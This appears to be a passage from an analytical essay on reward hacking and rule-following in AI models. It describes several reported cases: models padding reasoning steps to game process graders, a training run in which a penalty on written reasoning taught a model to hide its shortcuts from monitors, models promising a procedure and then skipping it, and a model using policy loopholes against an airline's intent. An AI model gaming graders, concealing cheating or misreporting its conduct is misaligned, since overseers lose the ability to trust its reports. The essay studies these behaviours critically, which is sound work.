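Process reward models were meant to help with this. They score each step of a model's written reasoning, which also helps the training algorithm locate errors in long solutions. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, warns that if the grader rewards steps that look plausible, the model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

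Which trick raises the total score depends on how the grader combines the step scores. Suppose it gives 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and an honest solution has four steps, one of them wrong.

| Total score | Honest solution | An easy way to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the steps | 0.75 | Add 16 trivial correct steps (0.95) |
| Lowest step | 0 | Write one safe step that commits to nothing (1) |
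| Sum of the steps | 3 | Repeat a correct step ten times (13) |

Models have learned similar tricks. In *ScalePRM* (2025), solutions kept getting longer when the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward, and they shrank to a single step under another method. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques of answers kept producing the same critique late in training. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

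Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a very small model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rewarding it only with scores for its reasoning steps. The scores climbed above 0.9 out of 1, but the model solved fewer than 4 per cent of the problems. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43 per cent of the rise in reward to style. The model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning when trained with a grader that estimated the chance of eventual success at each step. It wrote very little, and so avoided mistakes, when trained with a second grader that used the score of the worst step.

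These problems were far too hard for a model of that size, so it could hardly have improved honestly. The result is best read as a measure of what the graders would accept, which was a good deal. One grader's scores mostly stayed high even when Tiwari and colleagues paired a solution with an unrelated question.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports steps that were correct but added nothing, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of "ritualistic behaviors" in models that act through computer commands. If a rule requires a model to keep trying to fix a fault and testing the repair, the model can run the same test several times without fixing anything. The officials Merton described in 1940 had come to value their rules for their own sake, but reinforcement learning can produce the same ritual in a model that values nothing, because the ritual coincided with reward during training.

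The usual fix is to add another check. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one to catch repetition. *Lean4AgenticRL* uses a fixed program to detect repeated and empty commands, and the program can only subtract from the reward. This is a sensible design because a model can't earn points from the check, though it could still escape the penalty by varying its useless commands a little.

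### A penalty on the model's reasoning

Step rewards depend on what a model writes about its work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

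Suspicious words fell much more than openly discussed cheating did. If the 26 per cent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Openly discussed shortcuts fell from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the model's vocabulary would have seen a great improvement, even though the model was cheating more often and hiding more of it.

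In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This was one small run, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Its direction is consistent with the aircraft factory case, where mechanics learned to keep their taps out of the Air Force inspector's sight.

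This complicates the advice in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* to penalise the process. A developer can do that fairly safely when the process leaves a record the model doesn't write, such as a log of the commands it ran. If the only evidence is the model's own account, a penalty may teach the model to change that account.

### Promising a procedure and skipping it

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models promised with logs of what they did. In one task, the user told the model to open each of fifty files individually, without scripts or helpers. Under ordinary conditions, six models ignored the procedure in all 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times, then processed the files in a batch each time.

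The models could follow some procedures in other tasks. They kept an audit trail in 97 per cent of sessions when told to, but masked private information as instructed in only 4 per cent. When Shin took away the tools for delegating or batching the file task, compliance rose from zero to about 75 per cent. Without those tools, a model has little choice but to open files one by one, so the increase is better evidence that the models were able to do so than that they were willing to.

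Shin attributes this to training that rewarded the models for what they wrote without checking what they did. The paper includes a proof that such a reward inevitably produces a gap between promise and conduct. The assumption fits chat models from 2024 and 2025, like the six in the study, better than the agents of late 2026, whose graders can often check the effects of their actions. But grading only the effects might not help either, because an accurate summary of the files would earn full marks even if the model had batched them.

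These models broke the letter of their instructions, though they may even have served the purpose if the user only wanted a summary. But an auditor who must be able to swear to having read every file wants the procedure itself followed, so the summary is of little use. Nine people who saw only the text of the models' replies identified none of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied. The call centre's clerks who tick the box for a privacy notice they never read out would be just as hard to catch from the forms, but easy to catch from a recording.

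### The airline's basic economy rule

Other models keep to the wording but choose its most convenient meaning. In one test by Choi and colleagues, models handed over a single object when a user asked for "some". In another, models were given rules that were ambiguous because they lacked a comma. One kind of tax rule charges 30 per cent if the client lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10 per cent otherwise. An unmarried donor in New York pays 30 per cent if the donation is enough on its own, but 10 per cent if the client must live in Texas in every case. The researchers also swapped the percentages, so a model that always read such sentences the same way would gain nothing overall.

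In a card game with rules of this form, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched between readings of the rules to its own advantage more than the other models did, though far from always. It could also correctly state that its opponent would prefer it to score less. The tax results are harder to interpret because several models answered that the government would want the client to pay less, sometimes arguing that high rates can reduce revenue.

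A fuller case comes from τ²-bench, a test that Anthropic ran before it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the test, the model acts as an airline's service agent and must follow a written policy while helping a simulated customer. The policy did not allow changes to flights on basic economy tickets. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model noticed a clause that let any passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy. It proposed that the customer pay to upgrade to ordinary economy and then change the flights, which the policy permitted in that class. This was scored as a failure because the correct response under the test was to refuse the change.

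In the announcement, Anthropic called the solution insightful and legitimate, but added that in other contexts, cleverly getting around a constraint could count as reward hacking. In the system card, a longer technical document, Anthropic wrote that the policy was designed to prevent this outcome. It also described a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In its reasoning, the model dwelt on customers' troubles, writing "This is heartbreaking" about one whose relative had died. Anthropic said the behaviour appeared to come from empathy.

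Whether the model defeated the rule's purpose depends on what the purpose was. Suppose a basic ticket costs $120 and an economy ticket $180. The airline may only want people who change their plans to pay for it. If so, a customer who pays $60 to upgrade first does what the airline wants. Or the airline may want everyone who values flexibility to buy the economy ticket from the start. If these customers all know about the upgrade and one in ten ends up changing flights, they will buy the basic ticket and pay $126 on average instead of $180. The system card mentions that the model could also downgrade the customer after the flight change. If the airline then refunded the $60, these customers would pay $120 and the rule would have no effect.

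Most employers would probably forgive a human agent who did this once for a bereaved passenger. But a model that applies the policy this way may do it for everyone who asks, which would in effect change the airline's fare policy without anyone's approval.

The test also shows that a strict marking scheme can produce misleading scores. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 per cent on the original airline section, about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 70. After Anthropic corrected the section's treatment of these loopholes, along with other errors, Opus scored 87.8 per cent and Sonnet 77.4. The loopholes therefore explain only part of the change.

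The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to state that its intent was to prevent any path to a modification. The new wording worked roughly like a duty of good faith in a contract, ruling out tricks that the drafter had not listed.

### Teaching models the reasons

A company that buys a model can explain the purpose of each policy to it, as Anthropic did for the imaginary airline. Developers have tried to train models to look for the purpose behind rules in general.

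Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. It argues that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this does the person no good, might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than helping people. Anthropic also wants Claude to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to follow an odd restriction from a business if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it. A model that had learned this would have had some reason to leave the basic economy booking unchanged. The constitution still includes a few prohibitions that no argument is supposed to override, such as the one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

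OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, similarly says that models should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal text. It relies more than the constitution does on ranking instructions by their source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developers who build products on its models, then users' requests. In the airline case the airline is the developer, so a model following the Spec should consider what the airline wanted before it looks for a way to please the customer. It would still have to guess, because the policy gave no reason for the rule.

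Some evidence suggests that teaching reasons works better than drilling examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, much as pupils in Texarkana had learned the answers to their test. Training a model only to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test made of fictional dilemmas. Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

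The advice training seems to have taught the model something more general than which answers pass. But Anthropic was testing its own method on its own models, and behaving well in fictional dilemmas is different from behaving well on a long task with a tempting shortcut. Training with explanations also still needs a grader. If the grader rewards answers that seem to show an understanding of the constitution's reasons, a model can learn to write thoughtful-sounding paragraphs, just as Tiwari and colleagues' model learned to write elaborate mathematics.

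### Firm rules or judgement

Firm rules have advantages for AI. People can know beforehand what the model will do, developers can count violations, and users have less room to manipulate the model. A user can try to persuade a model that weighs reasons by, for example, claiming to be a nurse who urgently needs to know a lethal dose, but the claim makes no difference to a model that always refuses that request.

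The familiar argument for judgement is that a model following a rule rigidly will fail people in cases the rule's author didn't foresee.

Whether a firm rule or judgement works better depends partly on who is asking. Suppose a rule gives the right result in 95 requests out of 100, whoever makes them, while judgement gives the right result in 98 out of 100 when people are honest but only 60 when they are trying to manipulate the model. Judgement then makes fewer mistakes only if manipulators send less than about 8 per cent of requests. If a mistake with a manipulator does a thousand times as much harm as any other, judgement is better only if they send fewer than about one request in 11,700. Manipulators also tell each other what works, so both their proportion of requests and their success rate can rise.

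Schauer made a similar argument about the waiter who is a poor judge of dogs. By this reasoning, firm rules are better where mistakes would be catastrophic and people have a motive to cause them, and judgement is better for most of a model's everyday work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both settled on roughly this division. Many cases fall in between, including the airline's, where a mistake costs $54. In these cases, either approach is tolerable as long as someone reads the logs.

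The case for rules is also stronger for a model than for a workforce, because copies of one model doing the same work can all misread a situation in the same way at once. When 10,000 clerks use their discretion, their mistakes vary and some colleagues will notice them.

### Where the comparison with workers fails

The railwaymen of 1972 would have stopped working to rule for a good enough pay offer. Opus 4.5 made no demands and had no dispute with the airline, so no settlement could have ended the practice. Judging by its written reasoning, it kept to the letter of the policy to help the customer.

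Telling the drivers what the engine inspection was for would have achieved nothing, because they already knew. A sentence about intent was enough to change what Opus did, but that won't always work. The models that gave away a single object could already state what the user wanted, but they had a conflicting goal. Explaining a purpose probably works best when the model has no such goal, or when the explanation makes clear which goal should take priority.

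Models also seem less sensitive than people to the consequences they might face for using a loophole. Choi and colleagues gave them 36 stories written for research on people, including one in which a worker told to put "some paper" in the printer adds a single sheet. Unlike people, the models showed no consistent difference in how they responded to requests from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate. The models had no job to lose, and each answered a single question without learning how the other person reacted. Models that act over weeks and have become attentive to their graders through training might behave more like the call centre's frightened clerk.

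Workers end a work-to-rule when they have won, lost or run out of patience, but a habit that a model learned in training stays until someone notices it and changes the model or its instructions. Developers have to look for the habit, because nobody announces it the way a union must announce industrial action.
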